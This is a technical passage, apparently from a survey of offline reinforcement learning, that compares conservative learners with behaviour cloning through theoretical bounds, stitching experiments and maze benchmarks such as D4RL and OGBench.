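The calculations so far treated every value as exact, but a real dataset is finite. A learner may misjudge an action that appears only a few times, and some states will be missing from the data. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues derive limits on how much return a cloned policy and a conservative learner can lose because of these gaps.

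### A bound for each method

Both limits depend on how well the data cover the best policy. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its discounted time that the best policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of that pair in the data. The coverage coefficient $C^*$ is the smallest number for which

$$d^*(s,a) \le C^*\,\mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

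$C^* = 1$ means the data come from the best policy, and $C^* = 10$ means some step of the best policy is ten times rarer in the data than in that policy's behaviour. In the worked example, turning right at M makes up 5 of the 125 recorded transitions (4%) but 47% of the discounted steps in the best plan from A, so $C^*$ is about 12.

The theory assumes that each state has its own entry in a table and that the discounted reward of an episode never exceeds 1. The reward limit suits a task where a person marks each episode as a success or a failure. The effective horizon, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. $|S|$ is the number of states and $N$ is the number of recorded transitions.

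The cloned policy copies the recorded action frequencies in every state that appears in the data and acts at random elsewhere. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its expected loss relative to the best policy is at most

$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}.$$

The conservative learner estimates rewards and transitions from the data. It subtracts a penalty from each reward, larger for actions with fewer examples, and then runs full backups. Its expected loss is at most

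$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}.$$

With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million transitions, the two bounds are:

| $C^*$ | Cloning | Conservative learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.002 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 2 | above 1 | 0.16 |
| 10 | above 1 | 0.42 |

These upper bounds omit constants, so they show how the possible loss grows but not how much either method would lose. A bound above 1 is uninformative because no policy can lose more than the whole return.

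Cloning's bound rises steeply because a clone repeats the mistakes in its data. If the recorded actor errs in 1% of steps, it makes about one mistake over a horizon of 100, and in the proof one mistake can ruin the episode. The term $(C^*-1)H/2$ does not shrink with more data of the same kind, since it does not contain $N$. It can overstate the problem, because $C^*$ also rises if the robot starts from different places after training, even when every recorded action was the best one and a clone has no mistakes to copy.

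The conservative learner's bound comes from its pessimism. With high probability, the penalty is large enough that the learner never overestimates the value of its own policy. Its loss is then at most the amount by which it underestimates the value of the best policy, which is about twice the sum of the penalties on the steps that policy takes. $C^*$ limits how rare those steps can be in the data. Bad behaviour elsewhere in the data does harm only by taking up transitions that could have covered those steps.

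No algorithm can remove the dependence on coverage. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a matching lower bound for problems with a given level of coverage, so pessimistic learning from an estimated model is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

The main restriction for human labels is that the theory assumes every transition has a reward, so the theorem does not cover unrated steps unless their reward is known to be 0.

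### Perfect demonstrations leave nothing for labels to do

At $C^* = 1$, all of cloning's loss comes from states missing from the dataset. If the expert spends a share $p$ of its time in a state, a sample of $N$ independent transitions misses that state with probability $(1-p)^N$. The state therefore adds $p(1-p)^N$ to the expected share of time the expert spends in missing states. This is at most $4/(9N)$, because samples rarely miss common states and rare states take up little of the expert's time. The sum over all states is at most about $|S|/N$. Multiplying by $H$ gives the expected number of visits to missing states per episode, and each visit could lose the whole return.

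Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that no offline learner can do better than this in the worst case. For every learner, there is a problem in which it loses on the order of $|S|H/N$ when trained on perfect demonstrations. The data contain only the best policy's actions in the recorded states, so labels cannot identify a better one, and there are no labels or actions for the missing states.

### Critical states

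Demonstrations are rarely perfect, and labels can help if they show which mistakes matter. A robot crossing a large room can take many routes without harm, but at a narrow doorway only a few directions work. Kumar, Hong and colleagues call states like those in the open room non-critical and states like the doorway critical. A non-critical state has a large set of actions whose values are within $\varepsilon/H$ of the best, while the other actions are clearly worse. In the room, a cloned policy copies bad actions as often as they appear in the demonstrations, while a critic only has to learn to avoid them.

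The theorem applies when every policy spends at most $1/H$ of its time in critical states, or about one such decision per episode. In non-critical states, the probability that the reinforcement learner picks a bad action falls exponentially with the number of recorded visits. For cloning, the corresponding term in the proof falls only in proportion to $1/N$. The reinforcement learner's worst-case loss is then no higher than cloning's.

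However, the assumptions of this proof are hard to satisfy together. The full version assumes $C^* \le 1 + 1/N$, so the whole dataset should contain, on average, less than one transition that the best policy would never make. The proof also requires several examples of every action in every state, including bad actions. The mechanism is plausible, since a critic needs only a rough ranking of actions in an open room, but the theorem gives it little support for near-perfect data.

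### Noisy data

Recordings of an actor who sometimes leaves the best route show what happens there and how to get back. Kumar, Hong and colleagues therefore ask whether a conservative learner trained on noisy data can beat a clone trained on the same amount of expert data. They assume that every pair with $d^*(s,a) \ge b/H$ makes up at least a share $b$ of the dataset. The bound then becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}} + \frac{H}{bN} + \sqrt{b} + \frac{C^*|S|}{N}.$$

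The paper sets $b = \sqrt{H}/N$ and obtains a loss that grows as $\sqrt{H}$, compared with $H$ for cloning. But this choice makes the second term exactly $\sqrt{H}$, which is 10 for a horizon of 100, when the largest possible loss is 1. The term also stays the same however much data the learner has. In the numerical example above, no choice of $b$ brings the bound below 0.2, while the bound for cloning expert data is 0.01. So the proof does not establish that reinforcement learning on noisy data beats cloning on expert data. The paper's experiments, in which it often did, are better evidence.

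The general bounds support the weaker conclusion that, if both methods receive the same noisy data, the conservative learner's bound falls towards zero as the amount of data grows, while the imitation learner's does not.

### One improvement step or many

Kumar, Hong and colleagues also compare one improvement step with $k$ steps of the form

$$\pi_{j+1}(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_j(a\mid s)\, \exp\big(\eta H A_j(s,a)\big)}{Z_j(s)},$$

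where $A_j$ is the advantage under the current policy, $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $Z_j$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average advantage under the current policy is zero, so $\log Z_j$ is never negative. It is zero only if all the actions that the policy takes in that state are equally good. The theorem says that $k$ steps beat one step by at least the sum of the average $\log Z_j$, divided by $\eta H$, minus a sampling error of order $\sqrt{C^*H/N}$.

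The worked example shows how extra steps help. Suppose each step multiplies an action's probability by $\exp(Q/0.5)$ and rescales, with exact values recomputed every time. The data choose *move* at A with probability 0.20. The first step lowers this to 0.16, because M is still worth only 0.2 and *stop* has a higher value. But that step also makes the policy turn right at M more often, which raises the value of *move* for the next step. The probability of *move* then rises to 0.26, 0.50, 0.77 and 0.92 after the second, third, fourth and fifth steps. If the five successful episodes had labels of 0, the probability of *move* would fall at every step.

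The theorem shows that further steps help if enough improvement remains after the first, but it does not identify which datasets meet that condition. Kumar, Hong and colleagues expect the condition to hold where stitching is possible, and suggest that about $H$ useful steps would give a gain proportional to $H$. With returns capped at 1, the gain cannot keep growing in proportion to $H$.

### The dispute over the horizon

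Much of the theoretical case for reinforcement learning on long tasks rests on the belief that cloning gets worse as the horizon $H$ grows. In the classical argument, one small error takes the clone into unfamiliar states, where it makes more errors. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the loss can grow as $H^2$. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises older results in which the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case grows as $H^2$ for offline cloning and as $H$ for methods that can question the expert during training.

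Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of this gap comes from the analysis. They study cloning with its usual logarithmic loss. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the set of candidate policies $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, and returns lie between 0 and $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss relative to the expert is then at most

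$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The horizon does not appear.

The proof counts episodes in which the clone and the expert disagree at least once. Both visit the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. Disagreeing lowers an episode's total reward by at most $R$, however many mistakes follow. The older analysis counted errors at each step and added up the reward lost to each one, which introduced an extra factor of $H$.

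For a table with one policy that applies at every time step, $\log|\Pi|$ is about $|S|$ times the logarithm of the number of actions, so with $R = 1$ the bound is about $|S|/n$. This matches the term $|S|H/N$ in the earlier bound, which has the factor $H$ only because it is written in transitions, and $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps contain $N = nH$ transitions. In the numerical example, a million transitions make 10,000 trajectories, and both expressions give 0.01. The same conversion removes $H$ from the conservative learner's bound, which becomes $\sqrt{C^*|S|/n} + C^*|S|/n$.

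A long task is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer reinforcement learning when the demonstrations come from an expert. The loss from copying a demonstrator who makes mistakes, $(C^*-1)H/2$, still grows with the horizon $H$. Foster, Block and Misra do not remove this loss, because they measure loss relative to the demonstrator, who may perform poorly. Their learner sees no rewards, so it has no way to improve on the demonstrator.

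Their result has other limits. The error bound still includes a factor of $H$ when the policy learns separate parameters for every time step. If the expert varies its actions, the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case, the same rate as the leading term in the conservative learner's bound. Human demonstrators vary their actions, so cloning's advantage (0.01 against 0.11) may be smaller with real people.

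Since then, the debate has moved from the horizon to what a network can represent. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) identifies a separate advantage of querying the expert during training when no policy in the learner's class matches the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that can represent the expert's value function but perhaps not its policy. If the learner has access to the expert during training, representing the value function is enough to imitate the expert. Offline, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class, and an important group of value-based imitation methods can fail even with unlimited data. These methods receive no rewards, so the result does not apply directly to learning from labels, but it shows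 that learning a value function instead of a policy is not automatically easier.

### Bellman completeness

The bounds of Kumar, Hong and colleagues grow with the number of states, so they are useless for camera images. A neural network avoids this problem by treating similar states alike, but the theory then needs assumptions about the set of critics the network can represent. The mildest assumption, realisability, is that this set contains the correct critic. Realisability is usually enough in ordinary supervised learning.

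Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved that having the correct value function among the candidate critics is not enough for offline learning, even when the data cover every state that any policy can reach. They constructed problems with two actions, a coverage coefficient of at most 16, and only two candidate critics, which include the correct value function of every policy. Every algorithm still needs at least on the order of $|S|^{1/3}$ samples to find a good policy, where $|S|$ is the number of states. This is on the order of a thousand samples for a billion states, and it grows without limit as the state space grows.

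The difficulty comes from extra data on states that no policy can reach, which create misleading patterns among the useful ones. A second theorem covers data that real policies produced, where the required number of samples grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the horizon. These problems are deliberately hard and do not imply that ordinary robot data behave this way.

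Most positive results also assume Bellman completeness, which means that backing up any critic in the set gives a critic that is also in the set. Completeness applies to every intermediate target, whereas realisability applies only to the final answer. A set that contains only the correct critic is complete, because a backup leaves that critic unchanged. If we add a critic that is zero everywhere, a common starting point, the set must also contain the reward function, which is the new critic's first backup. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that a richer set of functions can therefore violate completeness more than a smaller one, so using a larger network may not fix the problem.

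This matters for human labels because the labels make up the reward function. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of problems in which a small network of fixed size can represent both the best policy and the correct critic. But the rewards vary so irregularly across states that, to be Bellman-complete, a two-layer critic needs hidden units in proportion to the number of states. People's ratings may be irregular in this way even when the task is simple.

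Recent work shows that learning is guaranteed only under narrow combinations of assumptions about the critics and the data. According to the summary in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026), data that cover only one good policy are enough if the critics are complete and can represent the value of every policy. The paper proves that if the critics can represent only the best policy's value, completeness is not enough in general, although it is enough for linear classes. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to this theory, lists as open whether learning is possible without completeness when the critics can represent the value of every policy and the data consist of whole trajectories that cover one good policy.

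Ratings of whole episodes give even less information, because the learner must also work out which steps led to the rating. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides a guarantee for this case, but the guarantee again relies on generalised forms of realisability and completeness.

### Learning from returns without backups

Return-conditioned learning avoids completeness by avoiding backups. It trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the state and the return that followed. After training, the user asks for a high return $g$. With unlimited data, the policy is

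$$\pi(a\mid s,g) = \beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)},$$

so an action becomes more likely if it often preceded that return in the data.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) prove in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that this method finds a nearly optimal policy if the environment is almost deterministic, the user asks for the right return and the data contain enough episodes that achieved it. The worked example does not meet the last condition. Every episode from A ended with a label of 0.3 or 0, so the best return the user can request there is 0.3, and the policy stops. The five successes from B do not affect what the policy does at A.

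Random outcomes cause another problem for policies conditioned on success. Suppose a risky action succeeds 10% of the time and a reliable one 90% of the time, but the risky action makes up 90% of the data. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded successes. A policy conditioned on success therefore chooses each action half of the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts, whereas a policy that maximises a critic's value estimates would choose the reliable action.

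The method can also need an enormous amount of data in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues give a four-state example in which the number of episodes it needs grows as $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so 20 steps require ten billion episodes. A learner with backups needs only enough examples of each transition. Filtered cloning has a similar weakness, because the share of episodes worth keeping may shrink exponentially as tasks get longer.

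A dataset that contains every action in every state does not solve this. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for any return-conditioned method that uses only the current state and the desired return, there is a deterministic problem with such a dataset in which the method still loses at least 0.5 of the return. The proof uses two problems with different rewards that give exactly the same records of states, actions and subsequent returns. The method cannot distinguish them, so it must fail in at least one. Zhou and colleagues propose learning a model of the environment, generating new trajectories that join parts of recorded ones, and training the return-conditioned policy on those.

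### States outside the data

These theorems allow a policy to behave well in states that are absent from the sample. If the set of critics is complete and small enough, the amount of data needed depends on the size of that set, not on the number of states. The same holds for cloning under Foster, Block and Misra's assumptions, except that cloning uses a set of policies instead of critics and needs no labels. In both cases, the generalisation comes from assuming that the correct function belongs to a limited set.

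The guarantees also assume that the same source could have produced the missing state. If the best policy must pass through states that the source never visits, $C^*$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Pessimism can then compete only with policies that stay within the covered region. *Learning When to Stop* obtains guarantees for an environment whose dynamics have changed, but to do so it also uses recorded trajectories from the new environment.

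None of these theorems guarantees that a label in a recorded state will improve the action in a state outside the covered region. That guarantee would need a further assumption linking the two states, for example that the same action has a similar value in both. As with the look-alike states M₁ and M₂, the labels cannot confirm this assumption.

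## Controlled experiments on joining trajectories

In the worked example, credit travels from the five successes back to state A because episodes from A and from B both pass through M. Trajectories in larger problems rarely meet like this. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which hardly ever does. A robot's state includes the position and speed of every joint, so two recordings of the same movement will almost never contain exactly the same state.

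As with the look-alike states M₁ and M₂, backups alone cannot join such recordings, so the network has to link similar states strongly enough. In that example, full backups rate *move* above *stop* only if the network carries more than a third of the label on *right* from M₂ to M₁. An experiment on stitching therefore tests the backups and the network together, and separating their effects takes careful design.

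### Exact and generalised stitching

Suppose no recorded trajectory leads from a start $s$ to a goal $g$. In exact stitching, one trajectory leads from $s$ to a waypoint $w$ and another from the same $w$ to $g$. In generalised stitching, one trajectory leads from $s$ to $w'$ and another from a different state $w''$ to $g$, and the two share no waypoint. Tabular backups can solve exact stitching, but generalised stitching also needs some way to treat $w'$ and $w''$ as alike.

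Bortkiewicz and colleagues also distinguish closed tests from open ones. In a closed test, the agent can reach the goal without leaving the states it encountered in training. In an open test, efficient solutions tend to pass through unseen states.

### Moving boxes on a grid

To test these cases, Bortkiewicz and colleagues built a task in which an agent carries boxes around a square grid. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a box and put it down. There are no walls to get stuck against, and the states are discrete, so the researchers can check whether the agent has been in exactly the same state before. All the methods are goal-conditioned, meaning they take the desired arrangement of boxes as an extra input.

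The study compares backup-based methods with return-based (Monte Carlo) methods. A return-based critic learns from what followed an action in the same trajectory, so it has no explicit way to pass credit between trajectories. The study tests two algorithms in both forms: DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, and C-learning, which learns to classify the states that an action leads to. It also tests contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), a return-based method.

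The Quarters task tests exact stitching on a 6 × 6 grid. In training, all the boxes start in one quarter of the grid and the agent has to move them to an adjacent quarter. In the test, it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it can do by making two familiar transfers in a row. With one box, DQN with backups was nearly perfect in both training and the test. The return-based methods did much worse in the test than in training, even with one box. These one-box results match the usual account of stitching. With more boxes, only DQN had any meaningful success in the test, and DQN's success rate was 0% with four boxes.

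Credit may have spread despite that 0%, because the agent can also fail by creating an arrangement of boxes that never occurred in training. It does this if it carries one box straight to the diagonal quarter while the others are still in the starting quarter. This cannot happen with a single box, so adding boxes turns a closed test into an open one. The researchers watched the failures and found that more of them involved unseen states as the number of boxes grew. They suggest keeping agents closer to the states met in training, much as Fujimoto and Gu's cloning term keeps a policy close to recorded actions. Conservatism might then help stitching by making the agent finish one familiar transfer before starting the next, but the study did not test this.

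The Few-to-Many task is closed. Some boxes start each training episode on their targets, but none start there in the test. On a 5 × 5 grid with three boxes, one of which started on its target during training, every method except return-based DQN did nearly as well in the test as in training. DQN with backups had almost no gap. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute return-based DQN's weak result to poor exploration. CRL also did well when tested with four boxes after training that required it to move only three.

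Bortkiewicz and colleagues class this task as generalised stitching because no training episode starts with every box out of place. But whether a box is out of place depends on the goal as well as the state. Suppose the test requires moving boxes from positions 1, 2 and 3 to positions 4, 5 and 6. One training episode may take boxes from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 5 and 6. Another may start with boxes at 1, 2 and 5, pass through 1, 5 and 6, and end at 4, 5 and 6. Both episodes include the arrangement 1, 5 and 6, so backups could join them exactly there. The success of the return-based methods is therefore the more informative result, since they cannot join episodes through backups. The researchers think their networks join the pieces implicitly, by representing related states and goals in similar ways.

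The size of the critic mattered more than the choice between backups and returns. When the researchers enlarged the critic from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024, test success rose for both kinds of method, and the gap between training and test narrowed. CRL, return-based DQN and C-learning with backups gained the most.

Using a quasimetric network did not help. This kind of network represents the distance to a goal in a way that obeys the triangle inequality, so going through a waypoint is never shorter than the direct distance, but the distance can be longer in one direction than in the other. In the Few-to-Many task with three boxes, a quasimetric version of contrastive learning learned more slowly than CRL and had a larger gap. This is probably because every move on this grid takes as many steps to undo as to make, so there was no need for distances that differ by direction.

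These results do not transfer directly to conservative offline learning. The agents trained online, which let them correct their critics' errors, and they collected 500 million transitions on a 5 × 5 grid where three boxes can be arranged in only 2,300 ways. None of the methods used a conservative penalty. The agents also chose actions directly from their critics instead of training a separate policy network, so no performance could be lost in extracting a policy from a good critic.

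The training signal was also unlike a scarce human label. DQN received a reward of 1 when all the boxes were in place, but the researchers also relabelled its past experience as if states it reached later had been the goal. C-learning and CRL need no reward. The study is good evidence that networks can join pieces of experience with or without backups, but it gives little information about how far one label spreads through a fixed dataset.

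### Start and goal pairs that never occur together

In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) tested stitching on fixed datasets. They note that researchers use the term for three abilities: preferring a rare good path to a common bad one, improving repeatedly on the behaviour policy, and finding a path between states that never occur in the same trajectory. Their study concerns the third. A one-step critic can also find such paths, as it does in the worked example when it assigns *move* a value of 0.18.

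They illustrate the problem with five states. Half of the recorded episodes go from state 2 through 3 to 5, and the other half go from 1 through 3 to 4. No episode goes from 2 to 4, however many episodes the dataset contains. Yet a clone of the pooled data that starts at 2 will turn towards 4 half of the time when it reaches 3. Ghugare and colleagues define combinatorial generalisation as the difference between success on pairs that such a clone would produce and success on pairs from the original trajectories:

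$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim \text{clone}}\big[\text{success}(s,g)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim \text{recorded}}\big[\text{success}(s,g)\big].$$

A value near zero means that the method handles new pairs about as well as familiar ones.

Both tested methods use goal-conditioned cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the current state and a state reached later in the same trajectory. RvS uses a simple feedforward network, while Decision Transformer uses a transformer that also takes the recent history as input. Neither method uses backups, and neither is ever trained to go from 2 to 4.

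Existing benchmarks are a poor test of joining trajectories. Ghugare and colleagues found that most start and goal pairs in the D4RL maze tests already occur together in the training data, so a method can do well without joining anything. This weakens later demonstrations on the same mazes. *QHyer* (2026), for example, illustrates stitching with a D4RL ant maze in which IQL reaches the goal while Decision Transformer heads towards another corner. IQL may well have joined recorded segments there, but reaching the goal does not prove it.

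For their own datasets, Ghugare and colleagues confined each data-collecting policy to one region of a maze, with only a small overlap between regions, and then tested journeys from one region to another. Both cloning methods struggled. Neither ten times more data nor extra layers helped Decision Transformer much. The result with larger critics on the box-moving grid was different, possibly because DQN there also trained on randomly chosen goals, whereas goal-conditioned cloning only uses goals that the same trajectory reached. A larger network cannot make up for combinations of state and goal that are missing from training.

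Changing the training goals did help. The researchers grouped similar states into clusters. They sometimes replaced a recorded action's goal, a later state in the same trajectory, with a state that another trajectory reached after passing through the original goal's cluster. RvS then improved on five of six maze tasks and on all four tasks with camera images. One image task had two keys, each worth a reward of 1. The agent collected exactly one key in every recorded episode, and the researchers tested the policy with a target return of 2.

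This augmentation joins trajectories before training starts, with no critic and no backups. It assumes that a policy that can reach one state in a cluster can also reach the others, which fails when a wall separates two nearby points. The experiments show that cloning alone does poorly on unseen pairs and that using similarity between states can improve it. The study included no conservative method with backups, so it does not show whether one would have succeeded on the same data.

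### Successes that need no joining

A policy can also pass a stitching test by accident. In a small problem with five states, Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformer ten times, and three runs solved the unseen pair of start and goal. Those three had learned to go up from the starting state regardless of the goal, which happened to be correct. The other seven had learned to go right whenever they received that goal, regardless of the state. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct action at the start depended on the goal, all ten runs failed. In a slightly larger problem, the same change reduced successful runs from ten to none.

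An earlier pair of tests shows the same effect and includes a conservative method. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' 2022 study of return-conditioned learning simulated a point moving around a wall towards a goal. In the easy dataset, some trajectories went upwards from the start and missed the goal, while others began elsewhere, crossed the first group's path and reached the goal. Return-conditioned RvS did almost as well as the methods with backups, because it only had to copy the usual movement from the start until it reached states where the recorded returns indicated the way to the goal.

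The hard dataset added trajectories that moved to the right from the start, away from the useful path, and these became its most common behaviour. RvS now failed, and TD3+BC also struggled, even though the researchers had tuned its coefficient over three values. They suspect a mixture of unstable training and the cloning term pulling the policy towards the distracting actions. That term draws the policy towards the mean recorded action, which here is a diagonal that follows neither path. The calculations predict this effect when useful actions are rare, but the experiment cannot separate it from instability.

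Zang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sub-Optimal Trajectory Stitching*, repeated these two tests with goal-conditioned cloning. On the hard dataset, return-conditioned cloning did worse than both goal-conditioned cloning and cloning the best 10% of trajectories. None of the trajectories from the start succeeded, so their returns did not indicate which direction was better. But they ended in different places, and a network can choose a direction based on which of those places is more similar to the desired goal. Goal-conditioned cloning can therefore look as if it has passed credit back from a success, when it has only generalised from one goal to a similar one.

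Their own method adds a component that chooses intermediate goals, with weights from a value function that does use backups. Removing those weights severely reduced performance on two ant mazes. In another test, they deleted the best trajectories from a dataset of a running robot and trained several methods on the rest. Both their method and CQL outperformed the best remaining trajectory. CQL therefore did more than imitate whole trajectories, but it did not necessarily join distant segments. The running task gives a reward at every step, so choosing slightly better actions throughout would also raise the total.

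### Wrong joins

The similarity that lets a network join trajectories can also cause errors. In *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated car on a line, which receives a reward of 100 for reaching the centre and a penalty for large actions. They built one dataset with actions within 0.05 of the best action and another with actions within 0.5 of it. To rule out errors from backups, they first trained the critic directly on the true values.

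The critic was accurate with the more varied data, but with the near-perfect data it assigned almost the same value to every action in a state, including very bad ones. The recorded actions were all similar and almost equally good, so the critic had no examples of much worse ones to learn from. IQL's critic showed a similar pattern. In a further test on simulated robots, the researchers measured how much updating the value of one action changes the values of others. With expert data, an update affected all actions about equally, while with more varied data it had less effect on actions further from the updated one.

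They then trained policies simply to maximise the critic, without any cloning term, and compared them with Decision Transformer:

| Simulated robot | Expert data: Decision Transformer | Expert data: maximising the critic | Mixed data: Decision Transformer | Mixed data: maximising the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 91.4 | −4.1 | 36.6 | 52.8 |
| Hopper | 110.1 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 92.1 |
| Walker2d | 109.2 | −0.2 | 66.6 | 91.2 |

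Kim and colleagues argue that such a critic may join trajectories wrongly. They found flat values and poor returns, which make wrong joins likely, but did not trace a particular one. A conservative penalty would prevent the collapse on expert data by keeping the policy near the recorded actions. But it could not restore the missing information, and labels cannot change the policy where all actions have the same value. Recordings of failures are therefore useful when learning from human labels, because a critic trained only on approved behaviour may not learn what makes an action bad.

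Backups can join trajectories at the wrong point even when the values contain no neural network error. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) calculates exact values on a small grid with two recorded paths. When every backup spans the same number of steps, a negative reward on one path distorts the values of nearby states, and the policy avoids the best first move. The best point to switch paths may lie between the points these backups connect. Conservative methods that lengthen their backups to limit overestimation could have the same problem.

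### Building the joins explicitly

Another way to test stitching is to replace long recordings with short ones. In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three existing methods lost between 18.6% and 36.9% of their average score on short recordings. The paper's own method, which shapes the critic's internal representation and discourages abrupt local changes in value, lost only 1.1%. This suggests that much of the loss comes from how the critic generalises between nearby states. Such comparisons are harder to interpret when the training procedure changes along with the data, as it did in *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), where four algorithms each lost about a third of their peak score in a similar switch.

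Several recent methods build the missing links themselves instead of relying on the critic to find them. They first learn how many steps apart two states are. A network $\psi$ maps each state to a point, with distances between points chosen so that

$$\|\psi(s)-\psi(g)\| \approx \text{the smallest number of steps from } s \text{ to } g.$$

Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close together in the maze but far apart by this distance. Training uses IQL's asymmetric loss and backups, with a reward of -1 for each step before the goal, so it needs no human labels. The distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent an irreversible change, such as breaking a glass.

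*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAS, a method that uses these distances to build a graph. GAS groups nearby states from different trajectories into nodes and connects nodes only a few steps apart. When the agent receives a goal, a shortest-path algorithm finds a series of intermediate goals, and a policy trained with DDPG+BC moves the agent from each one to the next. In the largest ant maze with short recordings, GAS scored 88.3, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 1.0.

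The cloning term in GAS applies only to the short movements between intermediate goals, so each movement can stay close to the data while the whole route differs from every recorded one. A strong penalty on individual movements therefore need not prevent stitching over long distances, if the route is chosen some other way.

The score also depends on how the map is built. GAS builds it only from states where the recorded movement was efficient, about 8% of the data in this maze. The score fell to 75.3 when Baek and colleagues included every state, and to 68.5 when they doubled the distance threshold that sets the map's spacing and links.

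GAS shows that the short recordings contained enough information to solve the task. It does not show that a reward spread back through them, because a graph search finds the route and the user supplies the goal. A single human label could supply the goal instead by marking a state. Ratings on a scale would be harder to use, since a shortest-path search ignores how pleasant or safe a route is.

*ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds joined trajectories to the dataset instead. It picks a target state that should be a set number of steps from the end of a recorded segment. One network proposes actions to reach that state, and another predicts the states those actions would lead to. The first network uses the difference between the predicted and intended states to correct its proposal. An ordinary offline method, such as IQL, then trains on the expanded dataset.

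The ablations separate the effect of good joins from that of extra data. Yu and colleagues used FQL, another offline method, on four hard movement tasks. The average score was 18.6 with the original data and 36.8 with ASTRO. Choosing targets at random gave 24.6, so about a third of the gain did not depend on choosing them well. Choosing targets by straight-line distance, from states that a cloned policy would reach, gave 25.9. On the largest maze, that version scored slightly lower than the original data, which shows that poor joins can do harm. A target that is close in a straight line may be behind a wall, where no short series of actions can reach it.

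Generated joins also change what conservatism means, because the penalty now keeps the policy close to a dataset that includes actions nobody took. Those actions are only as reliable as the network that predicted their results. A program can check whether a generated trajectory reaches a goal, but when the rewards are human labels, no person has judged the generated steps, so their ratings would have to come from a reward model.

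ASTRO provides unusually direct evidence about credit propagation because Yu and colleagues examined the critic's values as well as the policy's score. In a large ant maze with a reward for reaching the goal, the added joins raised IQL's average value from −111.17 to −94.58, and high values extended further from the goal. FQL's average rose from −87.55 to −80.49. DiffStitch, an earlier method for generating joins, raised the two averages by only 3.82 and 0.43. Better propagation is a more likely explanation for the higher values than overestimation, because the success of both policies roughly doubled in the same maze. The comparison changed the joins but not the reward. To measure how much the policy's first moves depend on the reward, the researchers would have to remove or move it, retrain on the same joined data and compare actions far from the goal.

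## Comparisons with behaviour cloning on benchmark tasks

Much of the published evidence on whether offline reinforcement learning improves on imitation comes from benchmarks, in which researchers train several methods on the same public datasets and compare how often each completes the task. These comparisons cover harder tasks and more methods than the stitching tests, but they do not separate the effect of the labels from the other differences between training procedures, including how carefully each was tuned.

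### What the maze datasets contain

In D4RL's AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", has to walk to a fixed goal in a maze. It receives a reward of 1 for arriving and nothing before that. The two larger mazes come with "play" data, in which the ant walks between hand-picked places, and "diverse" data, in which it walks between random ones. A policy trained by plain behaviour cloning should fail here because the recorded ant was often heading somewhere other than the goal. At a junction, the cloned policy turns each way about as often as the ant did in the data.

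AntMaze therefore tests whether a method uses the reward, but it is a weak test of joining trajectories. Ghugare and colleagues found that most start and goal pairs in these tests already occur together in the data, which a clone that takes the goal as an input can exploit. In *OGBench*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained such a clone on the large D4RL maze, and it reached the goal in about 40% of attempts. Earlier work had reported 20% and 23% for the same method on that maze's two datasets.

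OGBench is a newer collection of 85 datasets, some of which deliberately split up the useful behaviour. In its "navigate" data, a noisy expert walks long routes between random goals. In its "stitch" data, each trajectory covers at most four cells of the maze, so goal-conditioned cloning never trains on reaching a goal more than four cells away. A test route can require joining up to eight of these trajectories. In the largest ant maze, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), the start and goal can be up to 30 blocks apart. The football task divides the data by skill. Some trajectories show the ant walking without the ball, and others show it dribbling a ball that is already nearby.

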